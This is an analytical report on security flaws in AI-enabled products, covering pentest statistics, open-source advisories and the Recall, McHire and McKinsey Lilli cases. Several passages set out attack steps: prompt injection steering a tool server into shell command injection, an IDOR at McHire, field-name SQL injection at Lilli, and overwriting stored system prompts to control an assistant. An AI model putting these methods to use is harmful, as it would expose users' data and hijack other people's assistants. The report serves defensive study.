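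The survey suggests, though it didn't measure, one way speed could change what a review covers. Two-thirds of respondents spent more than half their week manually confirming findings. Benson notes that scanners that look for known patterns are poor at finding flaws that depend on context. A scanner can spot a password in a file, but it can't easily determine that order 48214 belongs to somebody other than Maya. A team with too much code and too little time may keep the scanner running and give up the slow manual work that would find an IDOR. This would shift attention from one kind of infrastructure flaw to another, whether or not the product had a chatbot.

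Only Cobalt's figures cover AI features in any detail. Cobalt's *Key takeaways from the State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) reports that 98% of organisations are building generative AI into their products and 66% regularly assess its security. Cobalt's press release says that 95% of firms had tested these applications in the past year. The 66% and 95% figures can both be true if many firms tested once but had no regular programme. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) describes the survey as double-blind, so respondents probably didn't know that a penetration testing company was paying for it.

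A year later, Cobalt found that the share of security professionals confident that they could keep up with AI adoption had fallen from 64% to 51%. It seems clear that many security teams feel rushed, partly because of AI features. But none of these figures measures whether rushed teams neglect the model, the infrastructure or both.

### Microsoft's Recall

In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds so that users can later search for anything they have seen on their computer. According to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*, the version that nearly launched kept its entire database unencrypted, and any app on the machine could extract it. After criticism of this design, Microsoft delayed the feature, rebuilt its security and then released it.

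The weakness was in how Recall stored its data, so an attacker could get the screenshots without manipulating a model. Checking which other programs can read a file is a standard part of threat modelling, and Microsoft, with its own AI red team and company-wide security practices, was better equipped than most companies to do it.

Outsiders don't know how Microsoft divided the review of its AI feature or whether the launch date affected it, so they can't conclude that the rush to release made reviewers forget about storage. The reviewers may have overlooked the database, or they may have objected and been overruled. They may also have decided that malware on someone's computer can already do so much damage that an open database adds little. All three explanations fit the public facts, but only the first would be a failure of attention.

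A later dispute makes the last explanation more plausible. About a year after the relaunch, a researcher who had broken the original version extracted data from the rebuilt one, using an ordinary Windows login without administrator rights or breaking the encryption. Microsoft replied that this was not a security bypass and that the feature was working as designed. More testing time would not settle this disagreement, because it is about authorisation, specifically whether a program that runs while the user is logged in should be able to read whatever the user can read.

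Microsoft did delay Recall after announcing it, so a launch date can move. In the weather case, by contrast, the leaders told the testers to stop. One obvious difference is that Recall's critics were outsiders who could publish what they found.

Recall has not spread far. Under 10% of Windows 11 PCs can run it, according to the BL:UF. Microsoft is also testing less intrusive alternatives. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, describes an app that stores only what the user chooses to save, and TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* covers a feature called Context Vault. Saving less by default limits what a thief could take even if the other protections fail. Microsoft is still apparently planning a wider rollout of Recall after some changes, according to a short German news item from November, *Windows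 11* (2026).

### Telling a shift from a cut

To show that deadlines shift review away from infrastructure in AI-enabled products, a study would need to find that infrastructure's share of the review falls as deadlines tighten, and that it falls further for these products than for other software. Even if 95% of CISOs feel pressure to ship, that isn't evidence that an AI feature takes review time away from the login page, because other software has deadlines too.

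A company with good timesheets could check whether deadline pressure shifts review hours from permission testing to the model. It would compare rushed and unrushed releases, separately for those with AI features and those without. Suppose that among releases without AI features, the rushed ones get 40% fewer hours of permission testing than the unrushed ones. If the drop is also about 40% among releases with AI features, deadlines are simply shrinking reviews. If it is 70%, something about the AI feature is taking up the additional missing hours. The company would still have to check that those hours went to reviewing the model and not to other work, such as meetings about it.

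Rushed products may differ from unrushed ones in ways other than their deadlines. Companies probably hurry the products that face the most competition, which may also be the newest and the hardest to review. The best comparison would use launch dates that moved for reasons unrelated to the product, such as a change in the date of a trade show. Counting the flaws found in each component is a poor substitute for counting the hours spent reviewing it. If testers stop looking at the admin page, they will report fewer flaws there, and the page will appear to have improved.

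The limited evidence on how attention is divided does not clearly show a shift toward the model. BCG, a consulting firm, found that fewer than 20% of companies had adopted prompt injection detection, which protects the model, or non-human identity governance, which is infrastructure that tracks the accounts and credentials software uses. If companies were focusing on the model at the expense of everything else, one might expect detection to be much more common than identity governance. This is only weak evidence against a shift, because the two rates could still differ widely (18% and 4%, for example) and adopting a control is different from reviewing a product.

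Even a proven shift in attention could sometimes be justified. If the furniture shop tested its order API thoroughly last spring and hasn't changed how anyone reaches it, spending most of the remaining 60 hours on the new assistant is reasonable. So researchers would have to record what earlier reviews had covered and what the AI feature had changed since.

Few companies will share their timesheets, but researchers could get some of the same information by adding one question to a survey. Security teams would mark which planned checks they dropped the last time a release ran short of time, using a list that includes jailbreak tests, permission tests and a review of the admin page.

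## What do penetration tests and vulnerability records find?

Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* compares what security staff fear about AI with what Cobalt's testers found in AI applications. In its survey, 450 security leaders and practitioners chose one or more AI problems that most concerned their company. Disclosure of sensitive information came first (46%), followed by poisoning or theft of data or models (42%), inaccurate data (40%) and leaks of training data (37%). Prompt injection came seventh out of eight, at 30%.

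In the 2024 test results, by contrast, SQL injection was the most common finding, at 19.4%, followed by insecure output handling (14.5%), prompt injection (11.5%) and stored cross-site scripting (9.7%). In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker saves a script on a website, perhaps inside a product review, and the browsers of later visitors run it.

This doesn't mean that security staff worry about the wrong things. None of the eight answers in the survey chart is a conventional flaw, so respondents may have had no way to say that SQL injection worried them. Cobalt also points out that most of the answers are outcomes, while the findings are ways of causing them. Someone at the furniture shop has good reason to fear that customers' addresses will leak, and an SQL injection in the order lookup is one way that could happen. The survey didn't measure whether that person would think to test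 the order lookup.

### Which side has more flaws?

The 2024 results can support opposite conclusions. The largest single type of finding is conventional, but the chart's five AI-labeled types together make up 38.1% of findings, compared with 29.1% for its two conventional types. The chart omits the types that make up the remaining 32.8%.

Most of that missing third is probably conventional. If the chart shows the seven most common types, no missing type can exceed the smallest one shown, 2.4%. The AI labels match entries in OWASP's list of ten risks for language model applications, and five of the ten are on the chart. The other five could add at most 12 percentage points, which would bring the AI-labelled total to about half. This upper limit would be too low if Cobalt's testers also use AI labels from outside that list.

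The labels also don't reliably show where a fix belongs. Insecure output handling means that a product passes the model's output to a browser or another program without checking it. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a health insurance app whose chatbot produces personalised guidance. Testers got the chatbot to include malicious code in this guidance that could steal health data. The model wrote the code, but ordinary software around the model could have stopped it from running.

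"Model denial of service", 5.5% of the findings, is similar. In Cobalt's example, testers sent so many heavy queries to a fraud detection tool's API that other users could not get through, and the fix included a limit on requests. Counting these two types as infrastructure reverses the order, with 49.1% for infrastructure and 18.1% for the model, though other ways of counting are also defensible.

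It is also unclear whether the testers reached the databases by typing into a search box beside the chat window or by getting the model to pass a malicious value to a tool. Parameterised queries would fix the flaw in both cases, but a tester who never opened the chat would miss the second route.

### Prompt injection moves to the top

SQL injection is no longer the leading flaw in AI applications. In Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), prompt injection has a frequency of 37.6%, more than three times its share in the 2024 tests. The last column below appears to show the percentage of findings of each type that testers rated high risk.

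| Type of finding | Share of AI findings, 2024 tests | Share of AI findings, 2026 data | Severity, 2026 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 11.5% | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Insecure output handling | 14.5% | 10.2% | 24.4% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4.2% | 6.2% | 28% |
| Excessive agency (a model with more permissions or freedom to act than it needs) | not shown | 4% | 37.5% |
| SQL injection | 19.4% | not given | not given |
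| Stored cross-site scripting | 9.7% | not given | not given |

The applications may have changed, since more products now have agents and document search. The testing may have changed too. A tester with a dedicated method for AI spends more time writing prompts, and may classify as prompt injection a finding that a colleague would have labeled differently two years earlier. CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026) reports that submissions about prompt injection to the bug bounty platform HackerOne rose by 540% in a year, which is consistent with either explanation.

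SQL injection may not have become rarer, because a vulnerability type's share of findings falls whenever testers find more of something else. Cobalt describes the risks as additive, meaning a web app with a language model can have both flaws.

The company does not say how many AI findings these percentages are based on. They all fit a total of 402, with 151 prompt injections, 52 of them severe, though a multiple of 402 would also fit. If the total is 402, some of the severity figures are based on too few findings to be reliable. The highest, 50% for insecure plugin design and model theft, would come from two findings, one of them severe.

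### Are the flaws in AI applications worse?

According to Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, testers rated 32% of AI findings as high risk, compared with 12% of findings overall. The AI figure was also 32% the year before. (A Cobalt press release from 2025 called it 32% of *tests*, which would be a different measure, because one test can produce many findings.)

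Two other testing companies also found serious flaws more often in AI applications. CyberCX (2026) found at least one severe flaw in half of its tests of AI applications, almost double the rate for web applications. In BreachLock's *Penetration Testing Intelligence Report* (2026), AI applications had a higher rate of critical and high-severity findings than anything else the company tests. But that rate was 12.7%, which is well under half of Cobalt's rate for AI applications and almost the same as its rate for all software. The companies therefore probably differ a lot in what they count as a finding and what they call serious.

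There are several reasons to be careful with the gap between 32% and 12%:

- Many AI applications are new, so their first test finds everything at once. Older software has often had several tests already, and its owners have had time to fix the worst flaws. A fairer comparison would be with the first test of a new product that contains no AI.
- Tests of office networks produce long lists of minor findings, such as expired certificates. BreachLock notes how strongly large network tests affect its own totals. Minor findings of this kind would lower the overall rate without making any chatbot more dangerous.
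- Testers have decades of practice in rating an SQL injection and only a few years with language models. In one of Cobalt's cases, they got an AI tutor for students to discuss human reproduction. Two competent testers could easily disagree about how serious that is.
- The customers chose themselves. A company that orders a separate AI test may have an unusually risky product, or it may be unusually careful. Companies that never order one are absent.

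All of these companies also sell AI testing, so they have a commercial interest in the results, but agreement among competitors is still some evidence that the numbers are right. AI applications probably do have a higher share of serious flaws at present, but the ratio of 2.7 is much less certain.

BreachLock's way of classifying flaws nearly guarantees its finding that 100% of the AI applications it tested had vulnerabilities from the OWASP list. The shares in its chart of AI findings add up to 100% across OWASP's ten categories, which leaves no place for an ordinary flaw. BreachLock lists broken access control under "sensitive information disclosure", and missing security headers, which are a web server setting, under "misinformation". A manager who saw only the category names would not know that some of the work belonged to the web team. The company also gives its 28% for prompt injection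 as a share of findings in one place and a share of applications in another.

Penetration tests miss some AI security incidents. In Cobalt's 2026 survey, 19% of organisations reported an AI security incident in the past year, another 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer. Cobalt attributes 44% of the incidents to "shadow AI", meaning employees' use of AI tools without approval. If an employee at the furniture shop pastes sales figures into a public chatbot, a penetration test of the shop's own assistant won't reveal it.

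### Why so many AI flaws stay open

In Cobalt's 2026 data, companies had fixed 38.4% of AI flaws and 77.3% of API flaws, but the two rates may not cover the same kinds of findings. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which analyses Cobalt's tests, confirms that the AI rate covers only high-risk findings and was the lowest of any type of test. Nothing published alongside the API rate specifies which findings it covers. It probably comes from the same comparison of high-risk findings, because it is far above 52%, the rate for findings of every severity.

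Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) states that two serious AI flaws remain open for every one that a company fixes, but a fix rate of 38.4% works out at 1.6 open flaws for each one fixed. That rate is also a large improvement on the previous year's 21%.

Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, attributes the low fix rate largely to flaws in the models themselves, which customers often can't repair. This is plausible for a company that rents its model, but it can't be the whole explanation. The most common finding in the 2024 tests was SQL injection, which the application's own developers can fix. And if prompt injections were unfixable, the fix rate should have fallen as they became more common, but it rose by 17 points. Customers can also reduce the damage without changing the model. When testers used prompt injection to extract personal data from a fintech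 company's fraud detection system, Cobalt says the fix included restricting which data fields the model could read.

Adrian Furtuna of Pentest-Tools.com told CSO Online that developers know how to fix an SQL injection but have no established procedure for a chain of prompt injections, so they hesitate even when the severity is clear. Benny Lakunishok of Zero Networks blamed slow fixes on ownership being divided among engineering, security, legal, procurement and business teams. Under either explanation, fixes should speed up as companies gain experience, whereas Ollmann's explanation gives no reason to expect this.

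Some companies also decide to leave a flaw unfixed. Cobalt describes security teams that join a project late and face pressure to approve it quickly, which leaves little time for repairs. A finding stays open in the data whether the company deliberately accepted a small risk or forgot about it.

Part of the gap may be due to the age of the findings. The 2026 data cover five years, and AI testing has probably grown faster than API testing, so more of the AI findings are recent and their owners have had less time to fix them. Comparing flaws that are all six months old would remove this problem.

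The time companies take to fix high-risk AI flaws also rose, from 19 days to 36. Cobalt regards this as progress because it thinks customers used to fix only the easy ones. This interpretation is reasonable, since the average leaves out flaws that are still open. A company that fixed one easy flaw in a day and left nine others open would have an average of one day.

The company would need to publish the fix rate for each type of flaw in AI applications to settle most of this. If customers fix 80% of SQL injections but only 20% of prompt injections, the model is the obstacle to fixing flaws. If they fix few of either, the problem is how they run their AI projects.

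### What open-source projects report

Penetration test results belong to the customer, so outsiders see only totals, but vulnerability records are public and researchers can read each one. GitHub, the site where many developers share code, keeps a database of security advisories, which are notices that certain versions of a package (a reusable piece of software) have a flaw. An advisory normally includes a severity rating and one or more CWE numbers from the standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

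In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected the 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that contained words such as "llm", "openai" or "langchain". The advisories covered 133 packages, and the researchers read each package's documentation to see what it was for. Language models were essential to 84 packages, which accounted for 226 advisories. Another 16 packages, with 34 advisories, were general tools that often support language models, such as databases for document search. The other 33 packages, with 35 advisories, had little to do with AI.

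The ten most common weaknesses across all 295 advisories are familiar. The table lists seven of them, and the other three let an attacker slow or crash a program by using up its resources.

| Weakness | Times recorded | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 24 | Input becomes part of the program's own code |
| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | 22 | Rebuilding saved data from an untrusted source can run an attacker's code |
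| Command injection (CWE-77) | 22 | Input changes a command that the program issues |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 19 | The same, with commands to the operating system |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 19 | A web page runs an attacker's script |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 18 | A file name leads outside the permitted folder |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 11 | Input runs as part of a database command |

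Shifat and colleagues found no new type of implementation flaw specific to language models. This is good evidence that AI packages have the same coding mistakes as other packages. It is weaker evidence about AI-enabled products as a whole, because maintainers publish an advisory when there is a faulty version to replace. If a jailbreak works on a rented model, no package has a faulty version, so nobody writes an advisory. Maintainers also choose their labels from a catalogue of mostly conventional weaknesses. The study leaves out flaws that companies announce through their own channels, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack on its Copilot assistant.

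The researchers suspected that something was missing from the CWE numbers, so they relabelled a random sample of 100 advisories from the two groups of AI-connected packages. Two researchers independently read each advisory, worked out how an attacker would exploit the flaw, and assigned one or more of the OWASP categories. Their agreement was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

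Of the 100 advisories, 44 were labeled supply chain risk, 20 excessive agency and 18 prompt injection. Thirty-seven had more than one label.

OWASP's supply chain category includes weaknesses in third-party tools and dependencies, and every package in the database could be a dependency of somebody's product, so it isn't surprising that the label is common. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, and it doesn't mean that criminals had tampered with 44 packages. Six of the pairings under this label were with missing authentication, a fault that the furniture shop's admin page might also have.

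Prompt injection, excessive agency and improper output handling are the categories in which an attack most clearly works through the model's behaviour. At least one of these labels applied to about 29 of the 100 advisories, counting each advisory once. In the other 71 or so, an attacker could probably exploit the flaw without manipulating a model's outputs or actions, although a few involved poisoned data.

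### An ordinary flaw that an attacker reaches through the model

GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025), one of the cases that Shifat and colleagues discuss, shows why one label isn't enough. It concerns a small package for building a tool server, a program that offers tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. One of its tools tells the user which application is using a given network port. The attack works like this:

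1. The model calls the tool and supplies a port number, such as 3000.
2. The tool pastes the number into a line of text and passes the line to the operating system's shell, which runs it as a command.
3. To a shell, a semicolon marks the end of one command and the start of another.
4. An attacker uses prompt injection to make the model supply a semicolon and a second command in place of the number. The second command could delete files.
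5. The shell runs both commands on the machine that hosts the server.

The coding mistake is the same one that lets "48213 OR 1=1" into the furniture shop's database. Programmers knew about it long before language models, so the advisory has the CWE numbers for command injection. Retraining the model would not repair the tool. The advisory recommends a conventional fix, which is to use a different function that passes the command and its arguments separately.

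But a reviewer who looked only at conventional entry points might dismiss the flaw. The tool has no web form, and its user is a developer checking a port on their own computer. An attack is realistic only because a model chooses the tool's input, and the model may have just read a stranger's web page. Shifat and colleagues found the combination of prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency in seven of the 100 advisories they studied.

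The GitHub Advisory Database rates this flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, but that may be too high. The vulnerable code declares the port as a number, so if the server enforces that declaration, it should reject a semicolon and a command before they reach the shell. The code was still unsafe and worth fixing, but a count of critical flaws would give it the same weight as one that anyone could exploit quickly.

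### What developers discuss before anyone files a record

Most security problems are never published in an advisory. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, looked for them where developers ask for help. They collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and from related GitHub projects, which they found by following links from the models.

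Searching for words such as "vulnerability" found only about 1% of these. The researchers labelled several hundred posts by hand and trained a small language model to recognise the rest. It flagged 312,868 posts, or about 14%. In a sample they checked later, 13.3% of the flagged posts weren't really about security. One, for example, mentioned malware only because its author was analysing malware logs.

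Only 320 of the posts had a CVE number, the identifier given to a publicly catalogued vulnerability. Nguyen and colleagues report this as less than 0.1%, though it is very slightly more. Official records clearly miss much of what developers deal with, but this figure doesn't show what share of vulnerabilities go unrecorded. A post can be a question about an outdated package or a concern that turns out to be unfounded, and a single flaw can produce many posts. When attackers inserted cryptocurrency mining software into Ultralytics, a popular AI package, the main thread alone had more than 150 interactions.

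The researchers then read 753 genuine security posts closely and sorted the problems into four themes. A post could contain several problems.

| Theme | Problems counted | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | Crashes from incompatible files, unsafe code execution, insecure default settings |
| External tools and ecosystem | 339 | Outdated or malicious packages, access tokens with too many permissions |
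| Model | 164 | Harmful output, manipulated prompts |
| Data | 77 | Leaks of sensitive data, corrupted data |

The first two themes make up 84% of the total. That figure is a little high because it counts 325 incompatibilities as system problems, such as a program crashing on a file type it didn't recognise, which many security engineers would call bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Without them, the share is 80%.

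The line between a model and ordinary software is also less clear here than the themes suggest. Unsafe deserialisation came up 85 times, and it often concerns model files. Developers commonly save models in Python's pickle format, which can run code when someone opens the file, so opening a model from an untrusted source may install malware before the user types a prompt. Testing the model's answers would not reveal this danger, because it comes from the file format.

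These developers mostly build and run models, so their problems may differ from those of a company that pays for access to one. The list of models dates from January 2025, before many of today's agents existed. The sample also drew about equally on the two sites, although GitHub supplied 97% of the flagged posts. Still, the researchers were not selling penetration tests, and their results bear on why AI flaws stay open. Outdated and untrusted packages came up in 24% of the posts, and fixes for them came up in nearly as many. Problems with a model's output came up in 11%, but the main remedies for model problems, better prompts and content filters, came up in only 4%.

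## What went wrong at McHire and at McKinsey's Lilli?

Outsiders reached other people's data in both McHire, a hiring platform for McDonald's restaurants, and Lilli, an internal assistant at the consulting firm McKinsey, without manipulating a language model. The people who got in published their steps and the companies replied, so the two cases show how an outsider gets from a public web page to that data, which totals of flaws rarely do.

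### McHire

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees use McHire, according to *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, a report on ian.sh by Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, the security researchers who broke into the site. Applicants chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai. The bot collects their contact details and shift availability, then gives them a personality test. In June 2025, after seeing Reddit complaints that Olivia gave nonsensical answers, Carroll and Curry spent a few hours examining the site.

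They started with the bot. They applied for a job at their local restaurant, finished the personality test and, while waiting for a human to review them, tried a prompt injection. It failed. Olivia seemed to be limited to preset replies, and they found no interesting APIs on the applicants' side of the site. They then tried the staff side:

1. Restaurant owners log in on a separate page, which steers McDonald's staff to single sign-on (one central company login that gives access to many services). Next to it was a smaller link for "Paradox team members".
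2. Carroll and Curry followed that link and typed 123456 as both the username and the password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant whose only employees were Paradox staff, so they still hadn't seen any real applicant's data.
3. They applied for one of the test restaurant's jobs and opened their own application from the restaurant's side. The page fetched it from an API, using an identification number of about 64,185,742.
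4. They lowered the number, and the API returned another applicant's details.

The last step is an IDOR, the same flaw that would let Maya read order 48214 at the furniture shop. The API returned the applicant's name, email address, phone number and progress through the hiring process, along with a token that would let the researchers log in as that applicant.

The missing authorisation check was probably a more serious flaw than the password, 123456. Carroll and Curry point out that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have read the same records. A better password would have kept the two of them out but not those other users. If the API had checked permissions, the weak password would have exposed little more than a fictional restaurant.

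### Sixty-four million records or five people

Carroll and Curry wrote that the flaws exposed the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says that five candidates had their information viewed. The figures can both be correct because the researchers looked at only a few of the records they could reach.

The larger figure is also uncertain. It appears to come from the identification number, which would give the maximum number of records if Paradox numbered them consecutively from one. There may be fewer people than records, since someone who applied to three restaurants might have three. Paradox says the records were chat interactions, not job applications, and that most contained no candidate's personal information. If so, fewer than about 32 million records contained any. Five of the seven records the researchers downloaded had personal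 data in them, but seven is too few to show that the company is wrong.

SecurityWeek's *McDonald’s Chatbot Recruitment Platform Exposed 64 Million Job Applications* carries a note that the editors changed its title because no information had leaked online. That matters to the applicants, but the number of applications that could be reached is more useful for judging how bad the flaw was, since the next person to find it might have opened more than seven.

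Paradox is confident that nobody else used the test account, which had been idle since 2019. That doesn't rule out misuse of the API, because an intruder with any other McHire login could also have changed the number in a request. The company's update doesn't mention whether it searched for such requests.

Carroll and Curry found no security contact to whom they could report the problem, a common gap among the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, so they emailed people at random. The password stopped working within two hours of their first message, and Paradox confirmed the next evening that it had resolved both problems. It also promised a security contact address and a bug bounty. "We own this," its chief legal officer told Wired, as quoted in TechRepublic's *Fast Food, Weak Passwords*.

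### Had anyone checked the account?

Paradox concedes that none of its penetration tests had identified the issue. It had also announced in February 2019 that it had passed two formal audits, one for ISO 27001, a standard for how a company manages information security, and one for SOC 2 Type II, in which an outside auditor reports on a company's controls (Paradox, 2019).

It is unclear whether those audits could have caught the account. Paradox set it up in 2019, according to Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today*, and it may not have existed when the auditors did their work. The company gave Krebs on Security (2025) another explanation, that its contractors did not have to meet its internal security standards at the time. That could explain a bad password in 2019, but not why it still worked in 2025, five years after Paradox began to require single sign-on with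 a second login factor.

Responsibility was also split between two companies. Tony Smales, a technology consultant, told Communications of the ACM that the failure was in Paradox's account management, because the account was outside McDonald's single sign-on. He also said McDonald's should have demanded proof that no default passwords remained. Temi Adebambo of Microsoft Gaming said that, in general, default passwords survive because the firm installing a system uses them to give its whole team access and expects the customer to change them at handover. Neither man claimed inside knowledge of McHire, and Adebambo's explanation may not fit because the test account belonged to Paradox's own staff.

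Default passwords are a problem outside Paradox too. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) found that nearly one in ten public installations of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to language models, accepted a default key or needed no login.

Reporting by Krebs on Security suggests that weak passwords were a habit at Paradox and not limited to the test account. In June 2025, malware on a Paradox developer's personal device in Vietnam stole hundreds of passwords, many of them slight variations on one another. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the Paradox accounts of several large clients, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. The malware also stole a login for Paradox's own single sign-on. Similar malware had infected another employee's computer in late 2024. Paradox replied that few of the stolen passwords were still valid. None of this shows that anyone took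 applicants' data.

### Lilli

McKinsey's consultants use Lilli, launched in 2023, to chat, analyse documents and search more than 100,000 internal files, and send it over 500,000 prompts a month. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent built by CodeWall, a security startup, broke into Lilli. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* reports that founder Paul Price said he was CodeWall's only employee.

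The agent first found Lilli's API documentation, which was public and described more than 200 endpoints (addresses at which an API accepts requests). CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* says that 22 of them required no authentication. One of these saved users' searches to a database and had an unusual SQL injection flaw.

A request to an API like this is usually written in JSON, a format that pairs each value with a field name. At the furniture shop, a request might have the field name "order_number" and the value 48213. Lilli's developers had parameterised the values, so putting "48213 OR 1=1" in a value would have achieved nothing. But the software pasted the field names straight into the database command, so an attacker could put the extra words in a field name instead. D'Angelo's *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* cites OWASP's guidance that parameterised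 queries don't protect the names of columns and tables. The usual fix is to accept only names on a fixed list.

The agent noticed the flaw because the database's error messages repeated the field names it had sent. It made 15 more attempts, learning a little about the query from each error, until the database returned real data. It then combined the injection with an IDOR to read individual employees' search histories. The operation took two hours and cost $20 in model use, Price told The Stack.

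### What CodeWall could reach, and what it read

The following counts are CodeWall's own:

| What was reachable | CodeWall's count | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million | How many the agent read |
| Files | 728,000 | Whether the agent could open them or only see their names |
| User accounts | 57,000 | Why there are more accounts than the 43,000 or so employees (former staff may account for some) |
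| Pieces of documents for Lilli's search | 3.68 million | How many the agent read |
| Model configurations, including system prompts | 95 | Whether an attacker could have changed all of them |

The files are the clearest point of dispute. CodeWall says there was a direct download address for anyone who knew where to look. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files were stored separately and "never at risk".

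McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. An investigation supported by an outside forensics firm "identified no evidence" that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement doesn't address employees' accounts, their search histories or the system prompts, so it is consistent with CodeWall's agent having read some of each.

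*CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a commentary by a writer who had no part in the test, is the most careful attempt to sort this out. It separates what was theoretically reachable, what the agent actually accessed and what it verifiably took, and finds that CodeWall blurs the three. The row counts could be totals that the database reported about itself. CodeWall published no screenshots or payloads (the exact text its agent sent), so outsiders can't repeat the steps.

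CodeWall also had a commercial interest in the story. Its report ends by inviting companies to try its automated testing, and SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* includes the McKinsey break-in in its coverage of the company's commercial launch in October 2026. But Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team read and amended the report before agreeing on a publication date. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the basic story, although it may not have checked every number. It is therefore well established that there was a serious flaw, but the evidence for its scale is CodeWall's own account.

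### Why a writable system prompt matters

According to CodeWall, Lilli's system prompts were in the database that the agent had broken into, and the injection could write as well as read. This would let an attacker use an ordinary database flaw to control the model's behaviour. An assistant that keeps its system prompt in a database fetches the stored text for each new conversation, so if an attacker overwrites that text, the model receives the attacker's version as its operator's instructions in every later conversation that uses it.

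An ordinary prompt injection leaves the genuine system prompt in place, which can counteract it, and usually affects one conversation or one user. An attacker who overwrites the system prompt replaces the genuine instructions for every user. Training the model to resist jailbreaks would help little, because the new instructions need not look harmful. For example, an attacker could tell the furniture shop's assistant that returns now require a small fee, payable at a certain web address, and the assistant would pass this on to each customer. CodeWall suggests that an attacker could have made McKinsey's Lilli subtly alter financial models, or put confidential information into answers that consultants might then copy into documents for outsiders.

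CodeWall wrote only that an attacker could have changed Lilli's prompts, and there is no public evidence that anyone did. Whether it was possible depends on details that CodeWall left out. The faulty endpoint's database account needed permission to save searches. An attacker could have changed a prompt only if that account also had permission to edit prompts and the injection allowed an extra command. CodeWall says a single request would have been enough. If McKinsey had restricted the account to the table of searches, the same injection could not have changed the prompts.

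CodeWall also claims that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail". *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* objects that this depends on the company, since some databases record every edit and some companies keep old versions of their settings. The worry is still reasonable, because code changes normally go through a review and leave a history, and a company that moves its prompts into a database may lose both without noticing.

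Storing prompts in a database lets staff correct a clumsy instruction in a minute, without waiting for the next software release. But it also lets anyone who can write to the database, including an intruder, change the instructions. D'Angelo makes the same point about the settings that decide which documents the assistant retrieves. An attacker who edits those settings can change the assistant's answers without touching the prompt.

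An admin page can give the same control. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx describe an AI assistant at a large unnamed organisation, which they examined after reading the coverage of Lilli. The assistant's server was running in debug mode, a setting that shows programmers detailed error pages. One malformed request, sent without logging in, produced a page that contained the administrator's username and password. The researchers could use these to read every conversation and change the assistant's configuration. As at McHire, the weak point was a staff login, and the consequence was the one that CodeWall described at Lilli.

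### Which review would have found the flaws?

The table below is a judgement based on the published accounts. Two rows also include some evidence of what reviews missed.

| Kind of review | McHire | Lilli |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Might have questioned the second login link | Should have asked who can change the prompts |
| Code review | Should have found the missing authorisation check, but probably not the password | Should have found field names pasted into a database command |
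| Automated scan | Could have guessed 123456, but would probably miss the IDOR | One common scanner missed the injection |
| Penetration test | Could have found both flaws, but Paradox's tests did not | Could have found the open endpoints, but outside tests reportedly did not |
| Regular check of staff accounts | Should have found an account unused since 2019 | Little help |
| Testing the model alone | No | No |

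Penetration tests reportedly missed the flaws at both companies, so simply ordering more of them may not be enough. Paradox admits that its tests failed. The only source for McKinsey is Price, who sells a competing service. He told The Stack that the firm's own tools and third-party tests had missed the problem for more than two years, which assumes that the faulty endpoint was there from the start.

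Limits on what testers were allowed to examine could explain both failures. To find McHire's IDOR, a tester needs to log in as a restaurant and then request the data of another restaurant's applicant. A tester with access only to the applicants' page would have got stuck at the same point as Carroll and Curry. At Lilli, a tester using the normal web page would never have sent a strange field name, because the page fills in the names. Neither company has published the scope of its testing, so this is a guess.

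Lilli's 22 open endpoints should have been much easier to find than the injection. A tester could have called each of the 200 endpoints in the documentation without logging in and noted which ones responded. Some endpoints are meant to be public, such as the one that handles logins, so someone would have had to review the results. But an endpoint that writes to a production database would have stood out, and requiring a login there would have kept CodeWall's agent from reaching the injection even if nobody had noticed the flaw. CodeWall itself ran the scanner that missed the injection, OWASP's ZAP.

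Testing the model alone would almost certainly have missed the flaws in both products. At McHire, the researchers tested the chatbot, Olivia, first, and it withstood their attempts. A red team that stopped there could have reported no problems while the API was exposing applicants' phone numbers. At Lilli, anything a tester typed into the chat would presumably have reached the database as a value, and the developers had protected the values. A tester might have gotten the model to reveal its system prompt, but that would not have shown that a stranger could edit the prompt.

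An AI red team that examines the whole product, as Microsoft's does, would have had a fair chance of finding the problems in either one. The team's name matters less than whether it may test more than the chat interface.

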